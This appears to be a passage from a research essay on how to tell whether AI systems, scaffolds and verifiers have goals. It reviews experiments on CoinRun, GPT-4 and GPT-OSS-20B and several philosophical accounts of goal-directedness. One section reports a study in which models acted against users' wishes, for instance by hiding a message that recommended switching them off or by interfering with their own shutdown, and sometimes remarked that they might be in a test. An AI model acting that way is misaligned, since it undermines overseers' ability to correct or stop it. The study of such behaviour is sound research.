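*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a version with a machine. Researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end, even if the coin was directly in front of the character. A second program, trained with coins in many places, went to the coin. In the original levels, both programs would have seemed to be pursuing the coin. Ding's reordering of answer options, described earlier, is a similar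 test for language models.

Following an object is limited evidence of a goal, because a program may be responding only to the object's appearance. A program that moved towards anything round and yellow would follow the coin even if coins became worthless. Swapping objects rules out a bias towards a place, but the experimenter has to change what the object does to rule out a bias towards an appearance.

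### Making the action unnecessary

Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. Their full definition also covers actions taken for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone.

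Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

But the added sentence changed the wording as well as the outcome, and a model might have learned to answer differently when a prompt mentions an ambulance. Another of their examples has a better control. They told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user said "banana" but continued if the user said "apple". The "apple" reply is a control like the injections on separate days in the rat experiment, because it makes a similar change without affecting the outcome.

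The examples of each case show one reply per prompt, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Reliably telling a 60% rate from a 50% rate takes about 400 samples per condition.

Ward and colleagues also describe a case where the test may mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user. But the addition also named the explosive, so GPT-4 may have refused because it recognised the subject or gave more weight to avoiding harm.

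In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe the same difficulty in studies of deception. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely. Smith and colleagues recommend varying a model's prompt in similar ways. They warn that a prompt can also change what the model believes or lead it to play a role, so it may be unclear what the experimenter has varied.

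### A large test on language models

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran the largest of these tests, with 628,653 samples from 23 models. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could act against its users' wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended switching it off. They then independently varied 12 features of the scenarios, including whether the unwanted action would work. In one scenario, an assistant could fail to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. In one version, this would achieve nothing because the user was due to meet the recipient later that day and could pass on the information in person.

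How often models took the action depended only slightly on whether it would work. Instructions to pursue a goal and conflicts between the model's goal and the company's mattered much more. When either had a clear effect on a model in a scenario, it increased the unwanted behaviour 92% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues see the slight dependence on whether the action would work as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent parts of the story than to consequences.

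They caution that they do not know whether the models understood which actions would work, and that this information was often less prominent than the threats and conflicts, which could fill several paragraphs. Another of their results suggests that some models did notice it. Whether the action would work affected how often three Claude 4.5 models remarked that they might be in a test, by about as much as threats and goal conflicts did. If these models noticed the information but it hardly changed their actions, that somewhat strengthens the case that they do not strongly pursue consequences.

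Järviniemi and colleagues compare changes in a behaviour's rate because the rate alone has too many possible explanations. A model that seldom interferes with its own shutdown may care little about survival, or it may seldom interfere with anything. Comparing cases where interference would prevent the shutdown with cases where it would not helps to distinguish these explanations.

The experiments measure changes in odds. An increase from 33% to 50% doubles the odds, and an increase from 1% to 2% roughly doubles them too. Voting would distort both comparisons. With eleven samples per vote, the increase from 33% to 50% would become an increase from 12% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about seven. The increase from 1% to 2% would be undetectable because both rates would be practically zero. Experimenters therefore need single samples to compare effects fairly.

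The behaviour was so rare that Järviniemi and colleagues had to rewrite their scenarios until it appeared. If someone rewrites a threatening scenario until a model misbehaves and then removes the threat, the model will probably misbehave less often even if the threat was irrelevant, because almost any change would undo part of the tuning. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. The scenarios are still unusual, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to ordinary use.

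### GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour and also examined its internals. In their grid task, the model saw a text map with walls and chose one move at a time, with instructions to take as few steps as possible. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, at a temperature of 0.7. On the smallest grids, 97% of moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79% on the largest. More walls also made the model less accurate.

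Rotating or reflecting the grids, exchanging the start and the goal, or swapping rows and columns did not change the task's difficulty and had no statistically significant effect on success or accuracy. The model had to make different moves on the changed grids to do equally well, so its consistency differs from that of a vote that keeps returning one answer.

The comparison could still miss a bias. Suppose the model does better when the goal is on its right, and goals are on the right in half of the grids. Reflecting all the grids would improve its results on some and worsen them on others, so the average would stay the same. The model's accuracy is better evidence, because every move on grids without inner walls was on a shortest route. A model that simply favoured one direction could not achieve this with goals in different places.

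The researchers also added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. This test resembles outcome devaluation. The large drop suggests that the model had fetched the key mainly because the door required it. But 75% of the moves that were not on a shortest route went towards the key, so some pull towards it remained.

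In the earlier example with two equally short routes, the model picked up the useless key in 67.3% of runs. The prompt may have contributed, because it explained how keys work and stressed that the agent needs one to open a door. It would also help to know how often the model took the same route when there was no key. The researchers ran that control, but they reported the average overlap between paths (about 66%), not how often the model chose each route.

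These results would look much more decisive with voting, where a scaffold runs the model several times in a simulator and then does whatever most runs did about the key.

| Useless key | One run | Vote over 11 runs | Vote over 51 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the grid without a door | 17% | about 0.5% | practically 0 |
| On one of two equally short routes | 67.3% | about 89% | about 99.6% |

Someone looking at the larger vote might conclude that the system wants keys but will take one only if doing so adds no steps. In single runs, the attraction to keys is much less definite. It sometimes pulls the model off its route and often has no effect.

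These figures assume that the runs are independent and that each kind of grid has one fixed rate. If the model picked up the key in 90% of runs on half of the two-route grids and in 45% on the others, the majority result over eleven runs would be a pickup 68% of the time overall, almost the same as the rate for single runs.

### Reading the model's map and plans

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activity, including one that predicted what was on each square. Just before the model began to reason, a small neural network identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39% on 11 by 11 grids. The neural network usually marked the goal's true square but also marked some of its neighbours, and its best single guess was on average less than two squares away. After the model had reasoned, the neural network's accuracy fell from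 75% to 60%.

Many moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on this reconstructed map, so the model may have been pursuing the goal with a faulty picture of the grid. But on the largest grids, 61% of the moves that were wrong on the map were right in the real grid, and overall the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the map did. Some of the mismatches between the map and the real grid may therefore come from the probe rather than from the model's own picture.

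Another probe tried to predict the next ten moves at once. It predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time from the model's activity after reasoning, compared with 42% from activity before. For longer sequences, activity from before the reasoning was more informative, and the probe used it to get the first five moves exactly right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because real routes contain many straight stretches. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to read from the model's activity but later moves harder.

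A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test whether the model used it, the researchers copied in activity from a run with a different start or goal position. Copying it at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying it at all layers always did. Replacing the activity at every layer is close to replacing the prompt, so the second result is less informative than it sounds. The model clearly has information about where the goal is and what it will do next, but the experiment did not find a specific internal state that controls its choice. A model asked only to describe the grid would also need information about the goal's location.

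### What mistakes can reveal

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mistakes in action* that the possibility of mistakes is central to goal-directedness in biology. An action directed towards a goal can come too early, last too long or happen when nothing requires it. They explain that such mistakes happen because organisms respond to markers, physical signs that usually accompany what matters to them. Blood platelets, for example, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injured blood vessel exposes, and have no means of detecting the injury itself. If they form a clot at the wrong time, it can block an artery.

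This account conflicts with the tests described above. Platelets would respond to the marker even if there were no injury, or if something else had already stopped the bleeding, so Ward and colleagues' test would not count them as intending to stop it. Hill and colleagues still call clotting goal-directed, because the organism needs it at some times and not at others. They judge mistakes by what a living thing needs to survive. A language model has no obvious equivalent, and when it picks up a useless key, that is a mistake only by the standard of the task in the prompt.

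Their emphasis on mistakes is useful even without that theory. A correct move rarely shows why the model made it, because many explanations predict the same move. Of the moves GPT-OSS-20B made off the shortest route, three quarters went towards the key, whereas random errors would presumably do so about half the time. These errors revealed an attraction to the key that the successful runs had hidden. Since 97% of the moves in that grid were on a shortest route, a vote before each move would have removed most of the errors and therefore most of this evidence.

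### What each explanation predicts

The table compares a stable bias in the model, a goal in the model and a target in the verifier. In the first two cases, the scaffold takes a plain vote and the predictions are for single samples. In the third, the model has no such goal, and the verifier picks at random among samples with equal scores. A real system may combine these, so its results may not fit a single column.

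| Experiment | Stable bias in the model | Goal in the model | Target in the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the selection | The single-sample rate predicts the vote at every n | The same | The favoured behaviour becomes rarer; with selection on, it becomes more common as n grows |
| Devalue the outcome | No change | The action becomes rarer, if the model knows of the change | Single samples do not change; the output changes only if the scores do |
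| Swap two objects | The action stays with the old place, unless the bias is towards the object's appearance | The action follows the object | The output follows the object, if some samples reach it |
| Guarantee the outcome whatever the action | No change | The preference for the action weakens or disappears | All samples score the same, so the output returns to the single-sample rate |
| Rotate or reflect the surroundings | Success changes where the bias no longer fits | The actions change and success stays about the same | Success may vary in single samples but varies less in the output |
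| Add a useless object | The model takes it if the bias favours it | The model takes it only by chance or when it happens to be on the way | The output includes it about as often as the top-scoring samples do |
| Examine the mistakes | They lean the same way whatever the outcome | Many would be right if the model's picture of the situation were true | Those that remain are mostly ones the verifier cannot detect |

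## Where a goal could sit: the model, the selection rule or the whole system

A stable bias, a goal in the model and a target in the verifier lead to different experimental results, but a researcher often does not know which part of a system to examine first. She can narrow this down by replacing one part at a time and checking which replacement changes the system's outcome.

### Swapping the parts

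The procedure takes four measurements of how often the system reaches the end state in question:

- with the original model and the original selection rule
- with the original model and a new rule
- with a new model and the original rule
- with both replaced

Suppose an assistant books hotels for a company and nearly always picks a cheap one by the motorway over a more expensive one in the centre. An observer thinks its goal is to save money. The table shows how often it books the cheap hotel in four imaginary versions of the system, which pair the original or a new model with the original or a new selection rule. The last column gives the interaction, which is the effect of using the original rule instead of the new one with the original model, minus the same effect with the new model. Zero means the change of rule makes the same difference with either model.

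| Version | Original model, original rule | Original model, new rule | New model, original rule | New model, new rule | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over a leaning | 98% | 60% | 2% | 40% | 76 |
| Verifier with a target | practically 100% | practically 0 | practically 100% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Rare suggestion | 95% | practically 0 | 0.3% | practically 0 | 95 |
| Ambiguous numbers | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 200 |

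In the first version, the original model suggests the cheap hotel in 60% of samples and the new one in 40%. The original rule takes a majority vote over 101 samples, and the new rule returns a single sample. Replacing the model reverses the system's usual choice, so the preference for the cheap hotel comes from the model. The vote makes each model's more common answer even more common, so it raises the 60% rate and lowers the 40% rate.

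The second version uses the same two models, but the scaffold draws 25 samples and a verifier picks the best. The original verifier ranks the cheap hotel first and the new one ranks it last, so the choice depends almost entirely on the verifier.

In the third version, the original model suggests the cheap hotel in 1% of samples and the new model in one sample in 100,000. The original rule is best-of-300 with a verifier that ranks the cheap hotel first, and the new rule is a plain vote. Changing either part almost eliminates the cheap bookings. The system needs both a verifier that prefers the cheap hotel and a model that suggests it often enough, so a researcher who changed only the rule or only the model would wrongly place the goal in that part alone.

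In the fourth version, neither the model nor the rule favors cheap hotels on its own. Both models suggest the two hotels equally often and write a number beside each suggestion. The original model writes the price, and the new one writes how much of the travel budget would be left. The original rule picks the lowest number among ten samples, and the new rule picks the highest. The original system books cheap hotels only because its rule picks the lowest number and its model's numbers are prices. Each model leads to the cheap hotel half the time when averaged over both rules, and so does each rule when averaged over both models.

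If a replacement model has the same leaning as the old one, the end state will not change, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the goal to the selection rule. This can happen even with models from different companies, because they can share their errors. A replacement that cannot do the task at all will remove almost any end state, so the researcher may wrongly attribute the goal to the old model.

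Replacing the model with a program that picks at random among the possible answers avoids both problems. If the program picked at random between the two hotels, a vote would book the cheap one half the time, but the second version's original verifier would still book it almost every time.

The prompt is also part of the system. MAKER's prompt contained the procedure that set the direction of its run, so another model that followed instructions well would have taken the same route. Testing two prompts as well as two models and two selection rules requires eight measurements instead of four.

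### Whether a part responds to its own effects

A model that favours the motorway hotel out of habit and a model with the goal of saving money could produce the same four measurements. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that separates them, under which a system is an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects, provided that it could learn of the change. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

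In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and heading left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice made the mouse slip three-quarters of the time instead, these figures would swap. A mouse that wanted the cheese would start heading left once it learned that the ice had changed, while a mouse that merely favoured the right would not.

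The experimenter finds out what the mouse wants by breaking the chain of effects at different points. If she makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The cheese leads to nothing further in this model, yet the mouse adjusts to where the cheese is, so the cheese counts as the goal.

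Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best possible response and never switch between equally good options without a reason. Language models meet neither assumption, so an experimenter testing one has to compare rates over many samples.

A vote counter fails the test, because the one in the travel assistant's scaffold would count votes the same way even if trains came to pollute more than planes.

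The verifier is a less clear case. If someone rewires the controls of the token on the grid so that the command "north" moves it south, a verifier with an up-to-date forecast of where each route ends will pass different routes, and the token will still reach its square. The scaffold as a whole therefore meets the definition. But the verifier's own actions are its verdicts, and it does not adapt to their effects. If someone changed the scaffold so that it carried out only rejected routes, the verifier would still pass the same routes as before.

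According to Kenton and colleagues, a program trained by trial and error is usually not an agent after training, because its way of acting is then fixed. They do count the program together with its training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour. Language models complicate this because they can learn of a change from a prompt while their parameters stay the same. GPT-OSS-20B usually ignored the key when there was no door to open, so it adapted at least partly to what the key could achieve.

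Engineers can also make a component appear to adapt when the effects of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater that someone alters so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, if refunds began to annoy customers and a firm rewrote its verifier to rank them last, the verifier would seem to have adapted, although the engineers made the change. An experimenter can check whether the system itself adapts by changing the effects of its actions in a test copy that nobody redesigns and recording what it does.

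Kenton and colleagues see this dependence on designers as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their direction from whatever created them.

The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the system. In one common design, a program called the critic predicts the reward for each action, and another called the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here, a critic whose goal is accurate predictions and an actor whose goal is to take actions the critic rates highly. With fewer variables, it finds a single agent whose goal is reward. A researcher who treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the reward. A model and a verifier divide the work in a similar way, so a researcher who examines each separately could miss a direction that they produce together.

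The procedure counts two agents with the same goal as one agent. It would therefore not distinguish a model and a verifier that both aimed to please customers from a single agent with that aim.

### Goals as inner representations

Some philosophers would want more than adaptable behaviour before saying a system has a goal. On one view, which Okasha considers for biology, something inside the system must represent the end state and help to bring it about. The argument is that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. For example, a model that favours the word "train" and a model that calculates emissions may recommend the same transport on every trip in a test. Their internal workings determine what each will recommend when a railway switches from electricity to diesel.

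*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, asks whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and looks for both internal representations and dispositions to act. The dispositions matter because a model can contain a representation that doesn't affect what it does. The grid-world probes found information about the goal but did not find a state that controlled the model's moves. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers a method that would identify an internal state as a desire if it did the job people ordinarily expect of desires. The paper argues that tools for looking inside a model cannot establish this without evidence from behaviour.

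What counts as inside an AI is also unclear. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals as ordinary text. Replacing that text would make the same model work towards a different goal. The goal is then represented inside the whole system but outside the model's parameters.

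### Goals as the best prediction

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to predict what it does. Dennett's account, on which MEG is based, is interpretationist. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explains that, on this view, the attribution must predict behaviour efficiently, including behaviour in circumstances that have not arisen, but need not correspond to any particular internal state. Very simple creatures could therefore have desires, and the view does not require consciousness.

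One argument for this view is that people attribute goals to one another and to animals without examining their brains. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a language agent that plans a Valentine's Day party and finds the agent well suited to this kind of interpretation.

Voting makes almost any behaviour predictable, but the interpretationist test also covers what a system would do in other circumstances. This largely avoids attributing goals to systems just because they use voting. For the biased travel assistant, "it always recommends the train" is a simpler explanation than "it wants to cut emissions" and predicts its behaviour equally well. It predicts better once trains pollute more than planes, because the assistant still recommends the train.

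*Do LLMs Have Desires?* shows how much the wider pattern of behavior can matter. Language models report consistent preferences when they choose between two outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved. The researchers gave models chances to achieve the outcomes they had said they preferred and measured the quality of their work. Quality changed when the prompt urged the models to try hard, gave them a role or suggested that the task was harmful, but not when better work would achieve a preferred outcome. A vote would make the paired choices look more consistent without changing how the models worked on these tasks. If a preference predicts only further answers to the same kind of question, an interpretationist has little reason to call it a desire.

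### Direction from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea, who helped to devise the scores for persistence and plasticity, and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock place the source of direction outside the thing that moves. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, call this source a field, a larger structure that surrounds an object and can guide it from wherever it is. Sea turtles find the beach where they hatched by following the earth's magnetic field. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their dung in a straight line away from rivals, and they lose their way if researchers fit them with shields that block the night sky. The animal's nerves and muscles are necessary, but they contain no information about where it should go. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, explain the homing torpedo in the same way, with the ship's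 sound as the field.

A field can be inside an organism as long as it is outside the part it guides. When biologists cut off a flatworm's head and tail and altered the electrical pattern in the rest of its body, the worm grew a head at each end. It grew two heads again after later cuts, although its genes had not changed.

In *An externalist teleology* (2021), Babcock and McShea trace the opposite view to Aristotle, who thought that human intentions guide artefacts from outside while an inner nature guides living things. They argue that everything directed towards a goal is guided from outside.

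This theory suits a scaffold well, because a verifier can direct random samples to one square of a grid even though the model that produces them has no information about the square. But the theory also counts a ball in a bowl as goal-directed, which Babcock and McShea accept as a minimal case. They answer the objection that almost anything could be a field by saying that the concept of a mechanism is just as broad.

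García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, thinks this leaves out an important difference. He calls a process terminal if it runs down towards greater disorder, as when heat spreads through a room, and targeted if it uses such tendencies to keep a system away from that state. Living things are targeted and produce their own sources of guidance. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, similarly base the goals of behaviour on how an organism maintains itself.

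By that standard, no ordinary scaffold has a goal of its own. People keep a scaffold's servers running, and its survival does not depend on whether the token reaches the square. The standard may be the right way to distinguish organisms from machines, but it does little to help predict what a scaffold will do, which is usually why people ask about its goal.

### Goals that belong to a group

In the insurer's scaffold, the majority answers broke a rule that every sample followed. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied this problem in committees and courts. In 2002 they proved that no voting method that treats all members and all questions alike can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that to stay consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject, and that such a group can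 be an agent in its own right.

The insurer could follow this advice by having the scaffold vote only on whether the loss was accidental and whether the customer reported it on time. Most samples answer yes to each question, so the scaffold applies the rule and pays the claim, even though two thirds of the samples recommended against paying. The decision to pay is therefore attributable more to the system than to its typical sample.

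List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend on its members, but they argue that nobody can work out the group's answer to a question just from the members' answers to that question. This is a reply to the objection that the group's attitudes are nothing beyond the samples and the rule, since those determine everything the group decides.

A more serious difficulty is that a scaffold may lack what List and Pettit's agents have: states that represent the world, states that motivate them, and the ability to act on both. A committee may have all of these if its members remember past decisions and try to act consistently with them. A program that counts 101 separate answers and then discards them has no such states unless another part of the scaffold supplies them.

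### Four systems compared

The accounts differ on four systems from earlier sections. The first is the travel assistant whose model simply favours trains. The second is the same assistant with a model that represents low emissions as its goal and chooses transport accordingly. The third is the token that random walks and a verifier bring to one square. The fourth is MAKER, which votes on each move of a procedure that researchers supplied. The table shows where each account would place a goal or source of direction.

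| Account | Vote over a stable bias | Vote over a model with the goal | Best-of-n with an external verifier | Step-by-step vote on a supplied procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to changed effects | Nowhere | The model, if its prompt reports the change | The whole scaffold, if the verifier's forecasts are current | The system together with the researchers who designed it |
| Inner representation | Nowhere | The model | The verifier | The prompt states the goal, but the procedure does not use it |
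| Best prediction | Nowhere, since the bias predicts as well | The model and the whole system | The whole system | Nowhere, since the procedure predicts as well or better |
| Direction from outside | Nowhere, unless the surroundings guide its actions | The model's goal, which directs its actions | The verifier, which directs the samples | The prompt, though only weakly |
| Group attitudes | Nowhere | The whole system may share the samples' goal | Possibly the whole system, with a goal that no sample has | Nowhere, unless the scaffold itself uses the goal |

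The verdicts on MAKER depend on the assumption that the model follows the procedure and ignores the stated goal. In that case, the prompt directs every move but cannot make up for most disturbances, so the direction is weak. If the model instead abandoned the procedure after a disturbance in order to finish the puzzle, MAKER would belong with the second system.

None of the accounts places a goal in the vote counter. All of them treat the model as the source of direction in the second system but not in the third. They differ on whether the third system's goal belongs to the verifier or to the whole scaffold. This makes little difference to an engineer, because replacing the verifier would redirect the token in either case.

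### When the selected outputs become training data

Developers can train a model on outputs that a scaffold has selected, which moves the effect of selection into the model. Suppose a model recommends the train in 60% of samples, and a vote over eleven samples raises this to 75%. If the developers train the model until its single samples match the vote, 75% of those samples will recommend the train. A second round of voting and training raises the figure to about 97%, and a third to nearly 100%. If the model starts at 40%, the same process lowers the figure to 25%, then to about 3%, and then to almost zero.

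Real training does not copy the rates this exactly, and in Africa and Mani's consistency training, selection seemed to matter less than how the models produced the new answers. But if training transfers the preference to the model, switching off the vote no longer weakens it, and the swapping procedure will locate the preference in the model. This is correct for the present system, but it hides the role voting played. A researcher can discover that role only if someone kept a copy of the model from before the training.

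A model trained on a verifier's choices can keep aiming at the verifier's target after the verifier is removed. Suppose that developers train a model on walks the verifier chose, all ending on a red square three columns east and one row north of the start. The model may learn either to head for red squares or to end at that position whatever its color. Moving the red square would show which it had learned.

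In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the training process may be an agent even if the finished model is not. The verifier then resembles the thermostat's designers, who shaped the device according to intentions it cannot revise.

Replacing the verifier may not help at this stage either. If the trained model takes the old route in 99.9% of samples, a set of 100 samples will include another route less than 10% of the time, so a new verifier that scores other routes higher will usually have none to select.

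### Harm and its remedies

A steady output can do harm whether or not anything in the system aims at it. Suppose an assistant assesses benefit claims, and 60% of the model's samples recommend rejecting one kind of valid claim, either because the model aims to reject such claims or because it has misread a rule. If the scaffold returned single samples, a claimant who applied three times would have a 78% chance of at least one approval. With a majority vote over 101 samples each time, the chance would be about 6% in either case.

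The agency can stop the harm immediately by sending every rejection of this kind to a person, but the longer-term remedy depends on the cause.

If the model has a stable bias, switching off the vote would reduce wrongful rejections only from 98% to 60%. Keeping the vote but correcting the model or its prompt so that 40% of samples recommend rejection would reduce wrongful rejections to 2%. The scaffold could also refer a claim to a person whenever the losing answer received at least 30% of the votes, which would catch nearly all the wrongful rejections in this example.

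More caution is needed if the goal is in the model. If the model rejects claims to save money, forbidding rejections may lead it to delay payments or demand unnecessary documents instead. Developers would need to retrain it, restrict what it can do and then test it in cases where rejecting a claim no longer saves money. Kenton and colleagues warn more generally that systems that pursue goals can go wrong in situations their designers did not foresee.

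When the goal is in the verifier, retraining the model can have little effect. If a verifier always prefers a harmful action, and retraining reduces that action from 20% to 2% of samples, best-of-300 selection still returns it 99.8% of the time. Developers should change what the verifier rewards. Until they do, drawing fewer samples helps, since best-of-ten selection would return the action only 18% of the time at the 2% rate.

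Developers need to rewrite a harmful procedure in the prompt and make the scaffold check the end state instead of only counting steps. If the harm comes from an interaction between two parts, as with the ambiguous numbers in the hotel example, changing either part may remove it, but a later upgrade to the other could bring it back. The developers would have to repeat the measurements after each upgrade. If they have already trained the model on the harmful outputs, they also need to restore an earlier version or retrain the current one, because correcting the scaffold alone would leave the behaviour in place.
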